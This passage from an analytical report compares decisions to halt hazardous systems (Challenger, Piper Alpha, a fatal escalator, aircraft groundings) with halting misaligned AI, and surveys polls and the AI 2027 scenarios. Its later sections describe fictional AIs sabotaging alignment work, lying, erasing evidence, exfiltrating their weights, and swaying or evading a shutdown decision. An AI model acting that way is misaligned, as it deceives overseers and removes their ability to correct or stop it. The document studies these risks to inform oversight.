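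An invented example shows how much the quality of officials' evidence matters. Suppose one alarm in ten is real. The company would halt 50% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones, while officials, deciding independently, would halt 30% and 10%. If either can order a halt, 65% of the dangerous models are stopped (1 − 0.5 × 0.7), but 14.5% of the safe ones are too (1 − 0.95 × 0.9). Over 100 alarms, the officials' power adds 1.5 justified halts and about 8.6 wrongful ones. That power is worth having only if leaving a dangerous model running is at least 5.7 times as harmful as a wrongful halt. If better evidence reduced the officials' rate of halting safe models to 2%, that threshold would fall to about 1.1.

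Most of that evidence would currently come from the developer, and the prospect of a shutdown order gives it another reason not to search thoroughly for incidents it would have to report. Perez therefore argues that outside evaluators should have an enforceable right to inspect models and challenge the developer's findings. California and Connecticut already protect some AI safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, so officials can also learn from employees about a model that its developer wants to keep running.

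## How other hazardous industries decide to stop

Perez's data on AI incidents do not show why people didn't stop a system when they could have. Older industries have better records. After a major accident, an official inquiry can question the people who kept a system running and find out what they knew, whether they could have stopped it, and what they expected to lose by stopping it.

### The Challenger launch

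The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Rubber is stiffer and seals more slowly when cold, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned NASA about this the night before the launch.

The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Thiokol recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the company's advice. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by standing by its recommendation.

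Instead, Thiokol's managers left the call for a private discussion. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager then asked the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided among themselves. After about half an hour, Thiokol recommended launching.

Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that its rockets were ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The evidence was too mixed to prove that. The worst leak of hot gas past an O-ring had come on the coldest launch, but another leak had occurred at 75°F, and the engineers could not quantify the danger.

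The NASA officials with the final say did not know about the dispute. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, spoke by phone late that night with one of them, Arnold Aldrich. He discussed bad weather in the area where ships would recover the boosters, but not the O-rings, because he considered that question settled at his level. O-ring damage had also led to a formal restriction on launching, which Mulloy had waived for six flights in a row without Aldrich's knowledge. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

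A short delay would have caused little disruption. Thiokol had first suggested waiting until the afternoon, and NASA had already postponed the launch by a day because of crosswinds. Mulloy was more worried about the rule that Thiokol's advice implied. If no shuttle could fly below 53°F, he said, NASA might be unable to launch until April. An AI developer could similarly worry that if it suspended one model for behaviour that its other models share, it would have to suspend them too.

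The crosswind delay also shows that NASA was willing to stop for a recognised hazard. But it had no launch limit for joint temperature, and Mulloy objected to creating one on the eve of a launch.

### How warning signs come to seem normal

The trouble with the joints had begun years earlier. The Presidential Commission found that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this kind of process the normalisation of deviance, in which people repeatedly accept something outside the expected range until it no longer seems like a warning.

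Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how engineers came to discount warnings of damage to the space shuttle. Some warnings were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, which convinced engineers they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because they arose in circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually damage became so routine that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

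Vaughan argues that staff throughout NASA knew about the O-ring damage, but that senior officials relied on the project engineers' judgement that it was safe. She doesn't think people were mainly hiding bad news. The Commission put more weight on managers' failure to pass information upwards, and its findings about the waivers support that view. But better reporting might not have been enough if each report had come with an assurance that the damage was acceptable.

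NASA halted flights to fix clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting damage from falling foam. NASA had set up a new safety office after Challenger, but safety staff at its centres still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

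The same thing can happen to AI developers. Models often misbehave in tests without doing harm, and each uneventful release can make reward hacking or minor deception seem more normal. This may be one reason OpenAI staff let a hacking test continue in June 2026 after finding the agents' message board.

People who have already accepted a risk may also find it harder to stop than a newcomer would. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to invest more in a failing project because one is responsible for it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked some business students to choose which division of an imaginary company should receive research money. After learning that their chosen division had done badly, they gave it about $13 million of a new $20 million fund. Students who were told that someone else had made the choice gave the failing division about $9.4 million.

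The students were spending imaginary money, so the size of the effect may be different in a company. But Mulloy was in a similar position, since accepting Thiokol's advice could have cast doubt on his six waivers. The result is a reason not to let the person who approved an AI model's release decide alone whether to withdraw it.

### Piper Alpha and the platforms that kept pumping

On 6 July 1988, leaking gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 men died. Two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, fed oil into the same pipeline to shore. They kept pumping, and because a valve on Piper Alpha apparently failed to close tightly, some of their oil flowed back and fed the fire. The burning oil heated high-pressure gas pipes until they burst.

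Most of the times below come from Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* (2018). The 22:15 entry comes from *Piper Alpha* (2024), a presentation published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers.

| Time | Piper Alpha | Claymore and Tartan |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | First explosion; communications fail | Both continue pumping oil |
| 22:15 | Oil fires burning | Claymore's manager receives confirmation of the fire and tells staff to keep pumping |
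| 22:20 | First gas pipe bursts | |
| 22:40 | | Tartan starts to shut down oil production |
| 22:50 | Second gas pipe bursts | |
| 23:00 | | Claymore starts to shut down oil production |
| 23:20 | Third gas pipe bursts | |

Two accounts give different but compatible reasons why the pumping continued. *Piper Alpha case history*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes managers who knew something was wrong but not how serious it was, and assumed they would be ordered to shut down if necessary. The Maritime Executive's *July 6 1988 the Piper Alpha Disaster* emphasises that the control centre of Occidental, which operated both platforms, had not given Claymore's manager permission to stop, and that restarting production would have taken several days at substantial cost. A manager who expects an expensive decision to come from above will wait for an order, and the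 explosion had made it harder for one to get through.

Macleod and Richardson conclude that shutting the oil lines would probably have made a difference, but that trying to empty the gas pipes faster almost certainly would not. They also think the platform could not have been saved once the first gas pipe burst. Claymore's manager had his confirmation only five minutes before that, so the other platforms probably needed to stop at the first sign of trouble. A customer or cloud provider running a misbehaving AI model could make the same mistake by waiting for instructions from a developer who does not yet know what is happening.

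Occidental had also passed up a much safer opportunity to stop. In an account published by the National Academies, Rae, who worked on Piper Alpha, says the company would normally have shut the platform for three to six weeks in summer to test its safety valves. In 1988, oil demand and revenue were too high to shut down, so the company did the work with the platform running. The first leak most likely came from a pipe where workers had removed one of those valves.

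### The escalator at Davis station

Passers-by at Davis station, near Boston, had almost nothing to lose by stopping an escalator that had trapped a man. Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of the escalator shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, and it caught his shirt and tightened it around his throat. According to Perez, people walked past for more than 20 minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on, but nobody pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

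Everyone who passed could see him and was allowed to stop the escalator. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* quotes the transit authority as saying that "anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency".

Diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people to feel less obliged to act when others could, may be part of the explanation. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were also listening.

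Even if five people each have an independent 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one will act is about 84% (1 − 0.69⁵). One person who believes the job is theirs alone is almost equally likely to act, so giving more people the power to stop a system may add little unless one of them is clearly responsible. At a station in Washington, a manager on duty stopped the escalators about 57 seconds after a rider fell, according to WMSC's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026).

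But bystanders are often more helpful than the experiment suggests. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one person intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The two people who pulled at McCluskey were also trying to help, and may not have thought of the button. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalators' stop buttons for fear of pranks, and ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them.

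After McCluskey's death, the Boston authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The rider had only a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes another accident in which passers-by pressed the button and the trapped person was unhurt. Three accidents are too few to show that the campaign worked, and news coverage of the death may also have made people more likely to press the button. But a reminder takes little effort, and AI companies could regularly remind staff how to stop a run and that they are allowed to.

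### Rights to stop work

Many industrial companies give every worker the authority to stop a job that looks unsafe. American law lets workers refuse a task that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, but it does not entitle them to shut down the plant. California went further after a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery, and its rules now let any refinery employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one.

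Good figures on how often workers use these powers are hard to find. The closest equivalent comes from aviation, where pilots are not just allowed but supposed to abandon a landing and go around if their approach is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is too fast. Perez cites a 2017 report for the Flight Safety Foundation that found they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most of the other landings presumably end safely, so pilots learn that they can ignore the rule.

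Letting anyone trigger a stop also invites misuse. The British train company Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. An AI company could limit this problem by letting only staff stop the AI and recording who did so, provided it did not punish honest mistakes.

### Automatic trips and signals that default to stop

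In process plants such as refineries, both people and automatic systems can shut down operations. Sensors monitor conditions such as pressure, and an automatic system closes valves in a set order when a reading crosses a limit. Many of these systems also move the plant to a safe state if they lose power or a signal. In 2017, attackers put malware into a Saudi petrochemical plant to reprogram its safety controllers. Investigators found the malware only because the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down.

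If people must interpret an alarm before responding, they can explain it away. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar condensation problem. The cause was a toxic chemical, and four workers died. People can also turn automatic protection off. The crew of the Piper Alpha oil platform had switched its fire pumps to manual because the intakes could suck in divers, and during the fire nobody could reach the pumps to start them.

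Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, a driver who ran over a small warning explosive on the track had to stop and then proceed with caution. If he then received no further signal, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal. A similar rule would have required the Claymore platform to stop pumping when it lost contact with Piper Alpha. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts applies the same principle.

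### Regulators' power to ground aircraft

Aviation regulators can ground every aircraft of a model before anyone has established what is wrong with it. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model on 11 March, the European regulator did so the next day, and the US Federal Aviation Administration followed on 13 March. The American order lasted until November 2020, and each aircraft then needed specified corrections before it could fly again. Grounding protects passengers once regulators order it, but they grounded the MAX only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

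The American regulator acted sooner with the Boeing 787, which it grounded in 2013 after two battery incidents that killed nobody. Airlines could resume flights once they had modified the batteries, even if investigators had not finished. Linking the restart to a fix makes it easier to order a halt on incomplete evidence, because everyone knows how the halt can end. A grounding also applies to every airline under the regulator's authority, so none loses passengers to a less cautious rival flying the same model.

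Courts may object to an order that is too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued another order with much the same effect. An order to halt all advanced AI because one model had schemed could meet the same objection. Years after the Piper Alpha disaster, British regulators used a narrower power to halt production on the Claymore platform because of five serious leaks in eight weeks, Energy Voice reported.

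### How far the comparison with AI holds

Accident inquiries examine decisions to continue that ended in disaster. They rarely examine similar decisions that ended well, or halts that proved unnecessary, so they are better at showing how a decision goes wrong than how often people should stop.

Warning signs are also vaguer in AI. Engineers can set a pressure limit because they know roughly what a vessel can withstand, but nobody has an equivalent figure for scheming. Odd behaviour also often has an innocent explanation. An advanced AI model is more like the shuttle here, an experimental vehicle that had anomalies on every mission, than a refinery. Automatic limits would therefore catch only some of the danger, so developers would also need to stop for the kind of ambiguous evidence that NASA tolerated.

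An AI may also work against the people trying to stop it. A train resists only through its momentum, as Perez points out. An AI could learn where the limits are and stay just below them, or alter the records that would trigger a halt. It might attack the shutdown system, as the human attackers did in Saudi Arabia. An automatic trip for AI would have to run on equipment the model could not reach.

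Besides the usual pressures against stopping, AI developers have to fear that a rival will overtake them during a delay. NASA and Occidental had no such fear when they faced a delay of only a few days, and they still carried on.

But pausing a training run is physically much safer than stopping a chemical plant. Shutting a plant down abruptly can cause the leak or explosion it was meant to prevent, so operators have good reason to hesitate. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, and can usually stop and resume later, losing some time and computing. It is therefore reasonable for them to stop on weaker evidence than a plant operator would need, and to accept more false alarms.

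Stopping AI agents already at work requires more care. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec shut down a burning locomotive on a parked oil train, as railway instructions directed. This left no engine running to supply the air brakes, which slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where 47 people died. An AI agent stopped halfway through moving money or updating hospital records could also create a dangerous situation, and instructions it had already sent might still take effect. Developers can reduce this risk by deciding in advance how people will take over an agent's unfinished work.

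## What people say they would do: polls, staff statements and scenarios

If a pollster had asked managers at NASA or Occidental whether they would stop work for a serious danger, most would probably have said yes. They could have said so without stopping any work, and the pollster would already have told them the danger was serious, which people at NASA and Thiokol later disagreed about. Similarly, people often say they would pay more for something than they do when they have to hand over the money, which economists call hypothetical bias.

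What people say is therefore weak evidence of what they would do, but it is still useful. Polls can show whether voters would back an official who ordered a halt. A company that has publicly favoured caution may find it embarrassing to do the opposite. Scenarios can show what might decide a close case.

### Polls on slowing or stopping AI

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults held this view in February 2026, while 19% were content with the pace and 2% wanted it to be faster. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports 64% in an AP-NORC poll published in October. About 8 in 10 people in that poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half thought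 the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, though respondents did not have to choose between these aims.

Large majorities preferred caution even in some polls that mentioned it could slow progress. According to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters chose a careful approach and 2 in 10 chose rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development.

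These costs are vague, and respondents might not expect to bear them personally. Nobody asked whether people would accept losing an AI tool they used every day, or a fall in their savings if AI shares dropped. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users who valued it protested until the company brought it back. It is easier to oppose an AI that does not exist yet. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of US voters, when asked, opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

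Support for stopping AI development, as opposed to slowing it, depends heavily on what other options a poll offers. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 US adults to rate several approaches separately. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between two policies at a time. Quinnipiac offered respondents four options at once.

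| Poll | What would stop | Alternatives offered | Share in favour of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Advanced AI development, until proven safe | None | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | AI more powerful than today's, until proven safe | No regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
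| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Powerful AI, until its safety can be evaluated | Slowing down, or two other options | 30% |

In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% preferred slowing AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans want to slow it but not stop it. The lower figures in the table are probably the better guide to a real decision, because managers dealing with a scheming model will usually have a milder option, such as more monitoring. But these questions are about AI development in general, and people might be more willing to stop a single model that had been caught working against its developer.

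The AI Policy Institute came closest to asking voters about a shutdown. In its poll, 86% of voters, including 83% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats, agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. But voters could support having a switch without supporting its use, and the pollsters did not ask who should press it or on what evidence.

Many people also answer such questions without knowing what current AI can do. Bryson Gillette found that just under half of adults knew AI can already deceive people, and even fewer knew it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Some answers were hard to reconcile. Among people who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, the highest share listed for any group. Yet "heavily regulated" development was their most popular option, so some must have supported both.

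These polls covered only Americans, and very few respondents will ever decide whether to halt a model. The results matter more for politicians. An official who ordered a halt could probably expect public support at first. A company that called the order unnecessary might struggle to persuade people, since 74% of adults told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Support might fall once a halt affected products that people relied on.

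### What AI companies' staff and leaders have asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

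The statement had 1,134 signers on its first day, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. By mid-September there were 1,293, and Perez notes that they included Anthropic's Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. These people chose to sign, so the total does not show what share of staff agree.

On the first day, 267 of the signers (24%) were anonymous, even though some of their bosses supported the request. Their reasons may have varied, but this suggests that staff may find it much harder to call openly for their employer to halt a particular model than to sign this request.

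The request was also cautious. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signers wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. One of his reasons was how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. Perez summarises his main proposals as evaluators embedded in the companies and coordinated checkpoints for new capabilities.

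*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) names OpenAI's Altman and xAI's Musk among the supporters, and Perez adds the head of Google DeepMind. Altman also committed OpenAI to the arrangement for embedded evaluators. Axios reports that he had already said in July that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training and that companies might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare.

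Less has happened since. In November, Amodei published a second essay with principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But the staff had asked for the US government's help, and Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has opposed slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage.

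### Joint slowdowns and promises to halt alone

A company that supports a joint slowdown has not promised to halt its own misaligned model. A joint slowdown mainly limits future models and also holds back rivals, so a company can take part without falling behind. A company that halts its own model gives up something it already uses or sells, while its rivals carry on. *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledges that companies face "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. That pressure is a good reason to want an agreement, but also a reason to doubt that a company would halt a valuable model on its own.

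Conversely, a company might oppose every proposed slowdown but still switch off a model it had caught scheming, because it did not want to depend on a model that was working against it.

Perez points out that the proposals to pace development leave open how people would stop a system that is already running, and who could authorize it. Amodei comes closer to this question in his second essay, where he writes that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Yet Anthropic's own policy commits it to delay in only two situations, and discovering that a model is scheming is not one of them.

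OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which makes pausing the default, is closer to a promise of this kind, but pausing inside the company is a much smaller sacrifice than withdrawing a model from customers. A promise covering public models would be more convincing if it named the evidence that would lead to a withdrawal and the person who would order it, because outsiders could then tell whether the company had broken its promise.

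A joint agreement could still make such a promise easier to keep, because a company that suspended its best model would fall less far behind if its rivals had already agreed to slow down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic thinks the leading AI companies should be ready to slow down together if AI starts to design the next generation of models.

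### The committee's vote in *AI 2027*

The best-known fictional account of such a decision is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. It describes an American company called OpenBrain whose best model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human and also runs the company's cybersecurity. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

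An older model, Agent-3, finds the first warning sign, which is that copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when researchers disturb them with random noise, as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking a lot about deception and AI takeover. It has to think about these subjects during alignment research, but it also seems to do so during other work. Each anomaly could have an innocent explanation, but together they suggest that Agent-4 is working against the company.

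The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 help design a more transparent replacement. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the press, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on a model that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it could lead to an AI takeover.

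Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. They also argue that slowing down would give up America's lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which OpenBrain would give Agent-4 more safety training, monitor it better, and continue at almost full speed.

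Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the "race" ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the "slowdown" ending.

In the race ending, quick fixes make the warning signs disappear without changing Agent-4's aims. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure none of it appears. China offers large concessions for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning. In 2030, a later AI system kills almost everyone.

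Even in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain investigates Agent-4 before switching it off. It locks the shared memory that lets half a million copies coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies about their earlier work, and the copies tell contradictory lies. Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that this would be "far more than enough evidence for most people". OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down. The company's next model makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

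The votes are not evidence of how a real committee would decide. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show how things might go better. They do not present the slowdown as a recommendation. They think it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4, in which case there would be no vote.

The story is more useful for showing how a company might overcome its reluctance. Locking the shared memory was much less drastic than switching Agent-4 off, and it helped produce the evidence that persuaded the company's leaders to switch it off. Real executives who disagreed about shutting a model down might still agree to restrict it while they investigated. But they could also use a restriction to avoid the harder decision, as the company does with extra training and monitoring in the race ending.

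### Whether the AI would let people decide

One reader objected that Agent-4 would know it had been caught, because it handled OpenBrain's cybersecurity and could read the discussions. It would then have tried to influence the decision. One of the authors called this the best objection they had received so far, and gave several replies:

- Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but not good enough at office politics to get the outcome it wanted.
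- If it could persuade the committee, the result would look like the race ending, so the objection is mainly a reason to doubt the slowdown ending.
- The committee might decide out of Agent-4's sight and lock the memory before it could react.
- Trying to escape while people were still gathering evidence would have been very risky for Agent-4.

The reader answered that locking the memory would take planning, coding and testing, which would be hard to hide from the system in charge of security. The reader also suggested that Agent-4 could have planted a hidden way back into the network, let a competitor steal it, or leaked damaging information about committee members who wanted to stop it. The author agreed that these strategies were plausible but doubted they were low-risk.

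If an AI can influence the people deciding whether to stop it, their votes depend partly on that influence and less on their own willingness to halt it. A company can reduce this problem by keeping a model away from internal company messages, but it would have to arrange this before it suspected the model of anything.

### A shutdown order that comes too late

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, explores what might happen if Agent-4 resisted. OpenBrain has two American rivals that are only a month behind. One of them, NeuroMorph, immediately withdraws a model after a change it made to hospital software kills four patients. The model knew the risk but did not tell the engineers. NeuroMorph spends more on safety, but soon starts using a successor internally because it is worried about falling further behind OpenBrain,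 even though it cannot rule out that the new model is misaligned too.

Agent-4 secretly lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights in case OpenBrain catches it. After a whistleblower leaks the company's concerns, the President orders Agent-4 and a rival company's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its records, and it draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour. Human experts find the results ambiguous, but the White House decides it cannot let an AI run if the AI is "more likely than not to be misaligned".

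The President then orders OpenBrain to shut down every running copy of Agent-4. The order comes nearly a month after researchers first circulated their concerns, and it cannot reach the stolen copy. Agent-4 sends its weights to computers around the world and later leaks them publicly. It tells foreign leaders that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance.

The President is willing to act on uncertain evidence, but the halt fails because Agent-4 has used the delay to put copies of itself beyond his reach. The scenario suggests he might be willing because the United States can keep using Elara-3, so it loses less by giving up Agent-4 than a country with no comparable model would. A real company could also make a halt easier by keeping an older model ready to take over its most important work.

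In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a way to avoid such hurried decisions. Axios' *First look* describes the plan, a verified slowdown agreed between the major powers that would delay superintelligence until 2040. If the plan worked, the argument that a rival was only two months behind would be much weaker. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, thought it worth recommending even if governments were unlikely to listen.

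### Tabletop exercises

The *AI 2027* team has also run war games, in which people play through a scenario and make the decisions. These could be better evidence than a written story, because the players don't know how the game will end. In the exchange with the reader, the author said that the hidden back doors, arranged thefts and leaks had never come up in these games, and suggested that the players might have lacked imagination. People planning a shutdown could therefore fail to foresee how an AI would resist it.

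The team does not appear to have published how often players shut an AI down after learning that it was misaligned. A count would be most useful if the organisers changed one thing at a time, such as how far behind the nearest rival was. If, for example, 60% of groups would halt the AI when the rival was a year behind and 40% when it was two months behind, the organisers would need about 95 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

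They would also need the right players. Volunteers who are already worried about AI may halt it more readily than executives would, and a player who gives up OpenBrain's lead does not lose a job or any money. Organisers could recruit people who hold similar positions in real companies and governments, but those players would still know it was a game.
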